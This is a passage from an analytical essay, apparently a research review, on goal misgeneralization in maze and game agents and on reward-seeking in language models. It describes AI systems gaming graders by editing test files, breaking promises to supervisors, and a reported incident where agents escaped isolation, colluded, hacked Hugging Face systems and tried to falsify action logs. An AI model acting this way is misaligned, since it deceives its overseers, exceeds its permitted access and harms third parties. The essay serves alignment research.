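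Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a strong sign of planning. It may be, but an agent with fixed habits would also be predictable, and its internal state might contain the information that its habits depend on. The Sokoban work shows why intervention is a better test. Earlier researchers had trained decoders to predict the player's moves from the network's internal values. Editing the network according to these decoders redirected it in only 20.7% of attempts, while editing the grids that represent the player's path redirected it in 53.2%.

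The foraging agents don't have an obvious target to separate, either. No single factor explained which patch an agent returned to. An agent was more likely to choose patches that it had visited recently or that had yielded more food, and in some runs it preferred places where it was less certain of its position. The published analysis is consistent with an agent that combines these preferences into a single score to compare destinations, but also with one that has a collection of separate habits.

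### Writing the search down

Breadth-first search suits networks that process everything in parallel. Each step marks a cell as reached if one of its neighbours was reached in the previous step, and a layer can apply this rule to every cell in the maze at once. Depth-first search is hard to parallelise in this way because where it goes next depends on which passages it has already tried, and after a dead end the next cell may be a long way back.

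A network that writes down its progress can work through a depth-first search one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues gave transformers a graph and the sequence of points that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the transformers had to name the next point. This only required them to continue to an unvisited neighbour or, if there was none, to identify where to back up to. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size they tried, whereas finding the whole path in one pass needs more layers as the lookahead grows.

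Depth-first search was still harder to learn on larger graphs. With graphs of up to 35 points, larger transformers learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total. The researchers also tried a more flexible procedure, in which a transformer selects a visited point with unvisited neighbours and then names one of those neighbours. Always selecting the most recently visited of these points would give depth-first search, and always selecting the earliest visited would give breadth-first search. The transformers had trouble with larger graphs here too.

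These experiments show that a transformer can learn to continue a depth-first search that someone else defined, but not that a language model free to reason in its own words would use one. Such a model could combine both methods, using its layers to look a few steps ahead in parallel and its text to record the longer route and the points to backtrack to.

In the depth-first experiment, the input didn't include a goal. The transformer learned how to explore, and something outside it had to decide when to stop. This separates the target from the procedure about as much as possible, since a search for the exit and a search for a red door would visit the same places in the same order until one of them stopped. A model that wrote out a breadth-first search for each red door in turn would be easier to distinguish from one looking for the exit, because its text would show it abandoning every other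 passage and starting again whenever it reached something red.

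## Have agents trained in mazes and games pursued proxies?

The closest experimental match to Harth's maze has keys instead of red doors. Matthew Barnett proposed it in 2019, the year before Harth's post. An agent walks around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. It would almost always run into a chest on the way to the next key, so it could do well by looking only for keys. In a maze with many keys and few chests, such an agent would keep collecting keys it didn't need.

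### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this game and trained an agent to play it. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It earned much less reward than in training.

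With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the most chests an agent can open is

$$\min(k, c).$$

The training mazes have fewer keys ($k$) than chests ($c$), so each extra key lets the agent open one more chest. In the test mazes there are more keys than chests, and any key after the first $c$ is useless. The rule for earning reward is the same in both.

Collecting a key brings the agent closer to a reward, just as reaching a red door brings Harth's model closer to the exit. Both are cases of what Hubinger and colleagues call side-effect alignment. But the agent needs keys to open chests, so it is putting too much weight on a necessary step. The red doors are an optional shortcut for Harth's model, which could seek the exit and ignore them.

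The agent may instead have learned to collect all the keys first and open the chests afterwards, which would make the keys a badly timed subgoal rather than a new final goal. This fits most of what Langosco and colleagues describe, but it fits less well with what the agent occasionally did with keys it already had. The game displays these in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. That looks like pursuit of keys for their own sake, although the agent also misunderstood the display. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, which would help to settle the question.

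In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in their own game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. Their agents also put too much weight on keys, even though they could see the whole maze. One reader of Barnett's proposal had expected that seeing the whole maze would make this less likely, because going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest would be easy to learn.

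Collecting surplus keys can reduce an agent's reward only slightly. In this version of the game, opening a chest at step $s$ earns a reward of $0.999^{s-1}$. An agent that opens three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60 earns about 2.89. If it first spends 50 steps on useless keys, it earns about 2.74, only 5% less. It loses a whole chest only if it runs out of time, after 128 steps. So even a maze that exposes the proxy may produce only a weak training signal against it.

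Neither experiment tests Harth's reason for using his proxy, which is that it speeds up the search. The agents' networks do the same amount of computation for every move, and the discount reduces their reward according to how many steps they walk, not how many cells they search. The experiments do show that an agent can come to overvalue something useful even when its training doesn't penalize computation.

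### Proxies that only coincide with the goal

In the other tests by Langosco and colleagues, the proxy was the place where the reward had always been or the way it had always looked. One of these tests is the coin experiment mentioned earlier. It uses CoinRun, a game from Procgen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 levels, the agent still got past the obstacles in the test levels, but it generally ignored the coin, which the researchers had moved.

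An agent that can't see the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence on the agent's behavior.

A second test used mazes containing a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept heading for that corner when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere.

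In a third test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

| Training reward | What the agent pursued in the test | Connection in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opening chests | Keys | Each key opens a chest |
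| Reaching the coin | The right-hand end of the level | The coin was always there |
| Reaching the cheese | The upper right corner | The cheese was always there |
| Reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem | The line was always yellow |

Only the first row resembles Harth's doors. The others resemble the red paint and the green arrow, though the division isn't perfectly sharp. A network that always heads for the corner doesn't have to detect the cheese, and Langosco and colleagues think moving right was easier for the coin agent to learn than moving to the coin. These proxies simplify the network's task, but they don't shorten its route or divide its search into pieces.

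Low reward in a new maze could also mean that an agent is just lost. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a route $\tau$. One is that a goal-seeking agent produced it, and the other is that a "device" did, which reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

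Here $R$ ranges over possible goals and $d$ over possible fixed rules, and $\eta$ is the probability given to each in advance. By their definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward and the first sum is on average larger than the second. They checked this on artificial routes in a grid of 20 × 20 cells. The probability that a route came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 for routes that led to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for routes that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The researchers wrote the procedure that generated these routes, so the check supports the definition but not any claim about the trained agents. The sums also become impractical to compute in larger environments.

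An agent that moves purposefully may still not have a single well-defined goal. The coin agent's network has two outputs: an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and is used only in training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic thus appeared to associate reward with the end wall. The researchers then let the agent walk through that wall. If the actor had the same target as the critic, it would have stopped there or come back, but it continued to the right in all 114 cases.

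The two halves of the network had learned different proxies. The critic valued being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so anyone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers, and an agent that just moves right while avoiding obstacles need not be one.

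### Which of two coinciding features wins?

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek found that poor image resolution could explain the agents' apparent preference for colour over shape in the yellow gem result. The original game shrinks its pictures to 64 × 64 pixels before passing them to the agent, which made the line objects invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew both objects and used mazes of 5 × 5 cells without dead ends. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training mazes, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

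Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

The reason is that the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line using either grid. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like its goal. If it uses the red grid, it can barely detect a green line, so the yellow gem is the better match. With plain black backgrounds, agents that had to choose between a red and a green line split roughly evenly.

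An agent's choice between the green line and the red line also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found rarer preferences. Only one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained a few dozen agents would probably miss a preference this rare.

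Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the encoding on purpose. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which sits on a dish in most training mazes. The network receives the cheese's position in one grid and the dish's position in six identical grids. The extra copies add no information, but they made agents trained in the ordinary way much more likely to pursue the dish. With only one grid for the dish, the agents were fairly robust even when the cheese and the dish were rarely apart in training.

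*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a larger version of the colour-and-shape design, with twelve objects that combine three colours and four shapes. Some mazes contain a distractor, an object that has no effect on the reward. Experimenters can use distractors to control how well each feature identifies the goal. For example, if a distractor has the goal's colour but not its shape, an agent that relies on colour alone can't tell which object to go to.

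When two features coincide, nothing in the task favours one over the other. The agent's choice can depend on pixels, copies or the random seed, so it is hard to predict, and a result from one game is little help in predicting the next. With keys and chests, the task itself favours keys, because they limit the reward in training. Barnett predicted this proxy, and someone who knew only the rules of the game and the number of keys and chests could have done the same.

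### Inside the cheese-seeking network

Researchers have looked inside a version of the cheese agent to see how it chooses between the cheese and the upper-right corner. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 cells at the upper right, rather than always in the corner. When the cheese is outside that area, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, identified 11 channels (grids of internal values produced by a layer) that track the cheese. By editing these values, they could make the agent head for other squares. They measured how strongly the edited network favoured the path to a chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mazes of 13 × 13 cells, editing a single channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese to the square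 worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

A network can thus represent the cheese's location in detail and still go to the corner. Finding a representation of the intended goal inside a model does not prove that the model pursues that goal.

A later analysis of the same network found that several channels in the layer just before the final decision seem to represent directions. One channel has high values when the route to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those in training, when its value is high enough, the cheese is almost certainly up and the agent goes up. When the cheese was somewhere other than its training location, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the value was high, but the cheese was usually in another direction. In these mazes, the channel often indicates the direction of the route to the corner.

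To check that the channel affects behaviour, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent then found the cheese 52% of the time, up from 40%. The proposed explanation is that many components each add weight to a direction, some based on the cheese and some on the corner, and the agent moves in the direction with the larger total. On this account, a developer could not fix the agent by finding "corner" in one place in the network and replacing it with "cheese", because the preference is spread over components that were all reliable in training and go wrong in different mazes. Harth's description of a search procedure with a target inserted into it therefore fits this agent poorly.

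### Keys with no locks to open

That picture better fits an agent trained on Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted into their keys-and-chests game. The agent has to reach a gem, which may be behind up to three locks. It must collect a blue key, then a green one and then a red one. In levels without keys or locks, the agent goes straight to the gem.

A researcher trained a small network on this game and then tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with the three keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

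This behaviour resembles that of the earlier maze solver that uses red doors as subgoals but keeps the exit as its final goal. Some of the Heist agent's training levels contained only the gem, so it learned to treat the gem as a goal in its own right, but it had no reason to learn that keys are worthless without locks.

The same network also passes a rough version of the test for a separate target. Adding one constant to all the values in a layer changed which object the agent went for, but it still navigated competently. With an offset of +4.8 in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. The gem was harder to select, and changes to the first layer gave the best result, 50%.

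Strongly negative values appear to mark the places the agent still has to visit and to rise towards zero as it collects each object. If so, the offsets would imitate a later stage of the game. In another test, the researcher set the values for three of the four arms to zero, and the agent always went into the remaining arm. This is better evidence than the offsets, because zero is a normal value for these channels, while the offsets can push them outside their usual range. The results come from one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in its training.

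### How many exceptions does training need?

When a proxy always coincides with the goal in training, pursuing either one earns the same score. A single example where they differ is enough to make the scores differ, but agents have needed many more than one to learn the goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that a larger share reduced it further. In the cheese experiment, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent continued to use the location as a proxy until this region was quite large. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the coin experiment and found that an agent could find coins anywhere in the level even when its training coins were spread evenly over only the rightmost 20%.

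Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the necessary share more systematically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible by the proxy and still fall short by the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level $z$, this can't happen:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi; z) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; z).$$

$V$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $R$ is the intended goal and $\tilde R$ is the proxy. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy is then also optimal for the intended goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can't get more reward on the level by changing its policy.

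Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that no policy can earn less than 0 or more than 1 in a level. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average shortfall is at most

$$\alpha \times 1 + (1 - \alpha) \times 0 = \alpha.$$

If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it may therefore stop at the proxy whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. For example, training that stops at 99% of the maximum could produce a policy that fails completely in one level out of every hundred. We need experiments to find out when this actually happens.

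The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0 and 100%. Their agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million with keys and chests. Together with the earlier coin result, the shares that ordinary training needed were:

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | 2% or less (no smaller share tried, except 0) | Langosco and colleagues |
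| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

Longer training helped a little. With the dish, a share of 0.1% was enough once training continued well past 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training did worse than most of the alternatives the researchers tried, even after 1.5 billion steps.

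These figures suggest that the break-even point calculated earlier for Harth's maze, one misleading maze in 200, is too optimistic. In the corner test, the proxy has no scoring advantage, so the break-even share is zero, yet ordinary training still needed about 10% exceptions. It might need more when the proxy saves work.

One alternative to adding exceptions by hand is to let training look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

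$$G(\pi; z) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi'; z) - V^{R}(\pi; z).$$

A second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary increases the share of such levels without anyone having to identify the proxy. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any mixture of the available levels.

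Looking for levels with high regret works better here than looking for levels where the agent scores badly. When the adversary minimised the agent's reward instead, it filled about 80% of its collection with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score in those mazes, so their regret is zero and the agent learned nothing from them.

In the corner test, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best method could also edit levels to make similar ones, and it calculated the highest possible reward exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

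The exact calculation is usually unavailable in practice, so the adversary has to estimate the highest possible reward in a level from the best result the agent has ever had there. This failed in keys and chests, the game with the most useful proxy. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimates the regret in those levels, which are the ones that matter. The editing method did worse than ordinary training, making this game the hardest to correct.

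If there were no distinguishing levels, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. The method also needs a correct reward in those levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the coin game, tried to do without that reward. Its agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, then continued to learn, without receiving its score, in levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that this agent learned the intended goal.

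If search time counts toward the reward, regret and average score can also favour different models in Harth's maze. Suppose the door-seeking model scores 1 point more than the exit-seeking model in an ordinary maze and 20 points less in a misleading one. The door-seeking model has the higher average score if fewer than one maze in 21 is misleading. But however rare misleading mazes are, its worst regret relative to the other model is 20 points, while the exit-seeking model's is 1 point. Training to minimise worst-case regret would therefore favour the exit-seeking model, if the adversary can find or build a maze with a red door in the wrong place.

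## Do language models keep pursuing what was useful in training?

Developers often train a language model to write code by running tests on its programs and rewarding it when the tests pass. Some models trained this way have learned to edit the test files instead of fixing the program. This may be a different problem from the one with the red doors. If the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, the model did what training rewarded, and the mistake was in the training objective. Harth's developers chose a sound objective, but their model pursued something else that had helped it score.

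We can tell these failures apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the rule used to train the model. If it scores well, the objective was flawed. For example, editing test files gets full marks under a rule that checks only whether the tests pass. If the behaviour scores badly even though the model is clearly competent, the model has probably learned a proxy. The agent that collected more keys than it could use had learned a proxy, since it lost reward under its own training rule.

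A model can also keep pursuing a proxy it learned from a flawed objective after developers fix the objective. Suppose they start restoring the original test files before scoring each program. Editing the files then no longer raises the score, so a model that keeps editing them is following a habit it learned under the old rule.

Scoring the behaviour doesn't fully reveal what the model is after, though. Suppose three models write code for a task in which one of the tests is wrong:

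| What the model pursues | Tests decide the score | The model learns that only code style counts |
|---|---|---|
| A program that does what the user asked | Correct program, one test fails | Correct program, one test fails |
| Passing tests | Program that satisfies the wrong test | Program that satisfies the wrong test |
| A high score | Program that satisfies the wrong test | Whatever style scores best |

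The model that pursues passing tests and the model that pursues a high score behave alike until the model's information about the scoring changes.

### Which motives does training select?

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, an account of this problem that focuses on which "cognitive patterns" in a model lead to actions that make training keep those patterns. A later piece by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that training should favour.

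*Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or their own survival through training, as an end in itself. *Schemers*, the subject of Carlsmith's argument, want to survive training only as a means to some long-term goal. *Kludges* pursue a collection of proxies that suit the training tasks, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or flattering the user. Harth's door-seeking model would be a kludge with only one proxy.

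A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all cheat in training wherever cheating increases reward, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. After training, a capable fitness-seeker could find new ways to obtain reward, and a schemer might disable the systems people use to oversee it. A kludge's proxies are tuned to its training tasks, so it is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar strategy competently. If that is right, a language model with a red-door problem would be less dangerous than one that pursues reward itself, even if both cheat equally often.

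The follow-up concedes that the account leaves out how a model's goals might change when the model reflects on them, and that this could turn out to be the main influence. The account also doesn't establish which of the three patterns a given model has. We would need evidence that can distinguish between rival explanations of the same behaviour, which *From personas to intentions* calls for.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

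In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test close to the one in the last column of the table above. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores it.

Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that describe the grader's preferences. The documents never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model might then just copy what it read.

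An early version of the test failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents claiming that EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to please users could similarly infer users' wishes from the grader's.

So the researchers set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature, such as double quotation marks, while the developer prefers the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. If $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's programs that have the feature, and $p_2$ is the share of the second copy's, the measure is

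$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader over the developer, and a negative value means the reverse. Zero could mean that it ignores both or gives them equal weight. The logarithm keeps the measure from shrinking just because a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and they may be right. Still, the result makes a small lean towards the grader hard to interpret, and a change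 during training is better evidence.

They looked for such a change in four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices between the other authorities showed little or no comparable change. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

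Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then it must either keep the promise or finish the task. One set of documents had the grader reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The checkpoints broke their promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
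|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's supposed preference from honesty to task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers found a similar contrast in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

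These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Still, a quirk in the documents can't easily explain the increase, because every checkpoint was given the same ones.

### Is the grader's approval a proxy?

Harth's training objective is a rule about routes, whereas a reward-seeking model pursues whatever the scorer approves. Pursuing the score is therefore different from learning the objective, and the two agree only as long as the scorer applies that rule. If somebody replaces the scorer with one that rewards long routes, a reward-seeking model will switch to long routes, while a model that pursues short routes will keep choosing them.

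The grader's approval can therefore be a very useful proxy for what developers want. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage models to pursue it because doing so scores well in many different environments. This advantage differs somewhat from the one in Harth's maze, where the doors reduce the search needed. Højmark and colleagues' experiments don't measure whether pursuing approval saves the model any computation.

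Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than a preference for red doors. A maze with a misleading door lowers the door-seeking model's score. Adding training cases need not lower the score of a model that correctly anticipates its grader, because the model does whatever the grader rewards in those cases too. In terms of the earlier maze experiments, its regret is zero on every level, so an adversary searching for high-regret levels would find none. If the model misjudges the grader, training can correct the mistake, but the result is a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader more accurately.

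### What models learn from cheating

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks with a flawed objective. The models got rewards for solutions that passed the tests, and both learned to modify the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their own test to find out whether each model had learned only that trick or had also become more sensitive to graders in general.

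On short Python tasks, they measured how much the grader's supposed preference changed the share of programs using a compact style of loop. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards that preference was 33 percentage points before Redwood's training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another language model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the trick alone doesn't explain the increase. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to adopt reward-seeking more strongly.

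The two kinds of failure are connected here. A flawed objective rewarded cheating, and the models appear to have learned a broader criterion that also affected tasks that involved no such cheating. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase in their measure during training could warn developers that a grader is rewarding something unintended, but nobody has tested this.

Two Anthropic studies from 2025 bear on the same question. The March study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, used invented documents to give a model beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score another model's outputs in training. The model then acted on those beliefs. Because the researchers instilled the beliefs on purpose, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

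The November study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, is closer to ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewarding a model for overt cheating can increase misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. One partial remedy is to word the training instructions so that they permit the behaviour the grader rewards. This narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what they reward, but models trained this way can still generalise badly.

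### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part. In Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' reasons.

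The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Ninety-seven showed some interest in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

An agent may seek information about the scorer without having learned to pursue it as a proxy. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. An agent given one of these could pass only by getting the scorer to accept something else, and information about the scorer was useful for that. The key-collecting agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful, but it has not been shown that agents here kept seeking information about the scorer after it had stopped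 being useful.

The scorer was flawed because it didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers it would have accepted. But they had read a paper about the tasks and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They were responding to their beliefs about the scorer rather than to its actual rule, and Højmark and colleagues look for the same dependence on beliefs about the grader.

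The agents' cooperation is a better candidate for a learned proxy. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do. One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Perhaps helping other agents was useful during training, and the agents kept doing it when it no longer improved their own scores. Redwood Research did not investigate this possibility.

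One of the investigators also wrote about the case for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. This explanation is partly convincing, but the instructions allowed only one method, and the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. If they were trying to complete the task, they must have counted getting a pass as completing it.

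On this evidence, the agents therefore seem more likely to have studied the scorer in order to pass than for its own sake. Earlier training could have produced this through a flawed objective, or through a sound one that the agents learned to satisfy by pleasing the grader. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one open question for root cause investigations is whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

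### Can behaviour or written reasoning reveal a motive?

Many researchers doubt that such evidence reveals what goal a model is pursuing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes without checking how often similar signs occurred by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

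Summerfield and colleagues object that studies of AI scheming often lack control conditions and describe models in terms of beliefs and desires when a more mundane explanation would do. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme. One study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a bad move would look the same. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's finding that o3 often tried to cheat, because o3 attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

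They also suspect that alarming stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody worries if a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. But if a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, the same conflict between instructions may be reported as resistance to human control.

The experiments with coding style largely avoid this objection. The choice of quotation marks, like the choice of dessert, is harmless, and the researchers compared opposite conditions and counted the results. The broken-promise experiment has the same controls, but it uses an artificial dilemma. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their published transcripts for effect.

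A further objection is that a language model can play many roles, so its choice in one invented scenario may be a poor guide to its choices elsewhere, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless offstage. Højmark and colleagues accept part of this, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. But if a model reliably acts to please a grader whenever it writes code, its users have a problem even if it is only playing a role.

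The two groups hold similar views on written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the text a model writes before answering reflects how it reached the answer. In one experiment, models often adopted an answer from a hint without mentioning the hint. Højmark and colleagues also consider such text an unreliable measure, which is one reason they tested behaviour. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions must have occurred without any written reasoning about graders.

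By measuring a model's internal activity, researchers can find things its text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Summerfield and colleagues would be cautious about the word "awareness", since an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. A result from Claude Fable 5 is harder to dismiss this way, because the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

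In the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents' motives from their written reasoning, although it was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. However, the agents' actions fit their stated interest in the scorer. Some put their own tasks at risk by setting up experiments to learn how the scorer worked. Many also tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning.

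The evidence lacks a control group. OpenAI could give the same agents only solvable tasks, or tell them exactly how the scorer works, and count how many still investigate the scorer. Agents that kept investigating would be better evidence of a learned proxy than anything in the transcripts. However, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI told the investigators that this model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

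## Is the example contrived, or merely a case of bad training data?

In *Inner Alignment*, Harth calls the red-door maze "thoroughly contrived" and adds that it "would not happen in practice". Harth defends the example as a way to explain only what inner alignment is, not why misalignment might be probable. Harth turns to human evolution to address probability, with reservations.

This is a good defence of a definition, which needs a clear example rather than a common one. But the maze is also used to argue that training might select the wrong objective because going from door to door is quicker. Whether that reason applies elsewhere depends on how many of the maze's contrived features it requires.

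### What the example needs

Harth's maze relies on five conditions:

- Red doors lie on the shortest path in every training maze, and the exit is one of them.
- There are no red doors anywhere else.
- Training rewards speed.
- The network is able to search.
- Nothing in training makes it worthwhile to keep the exit as the goal.

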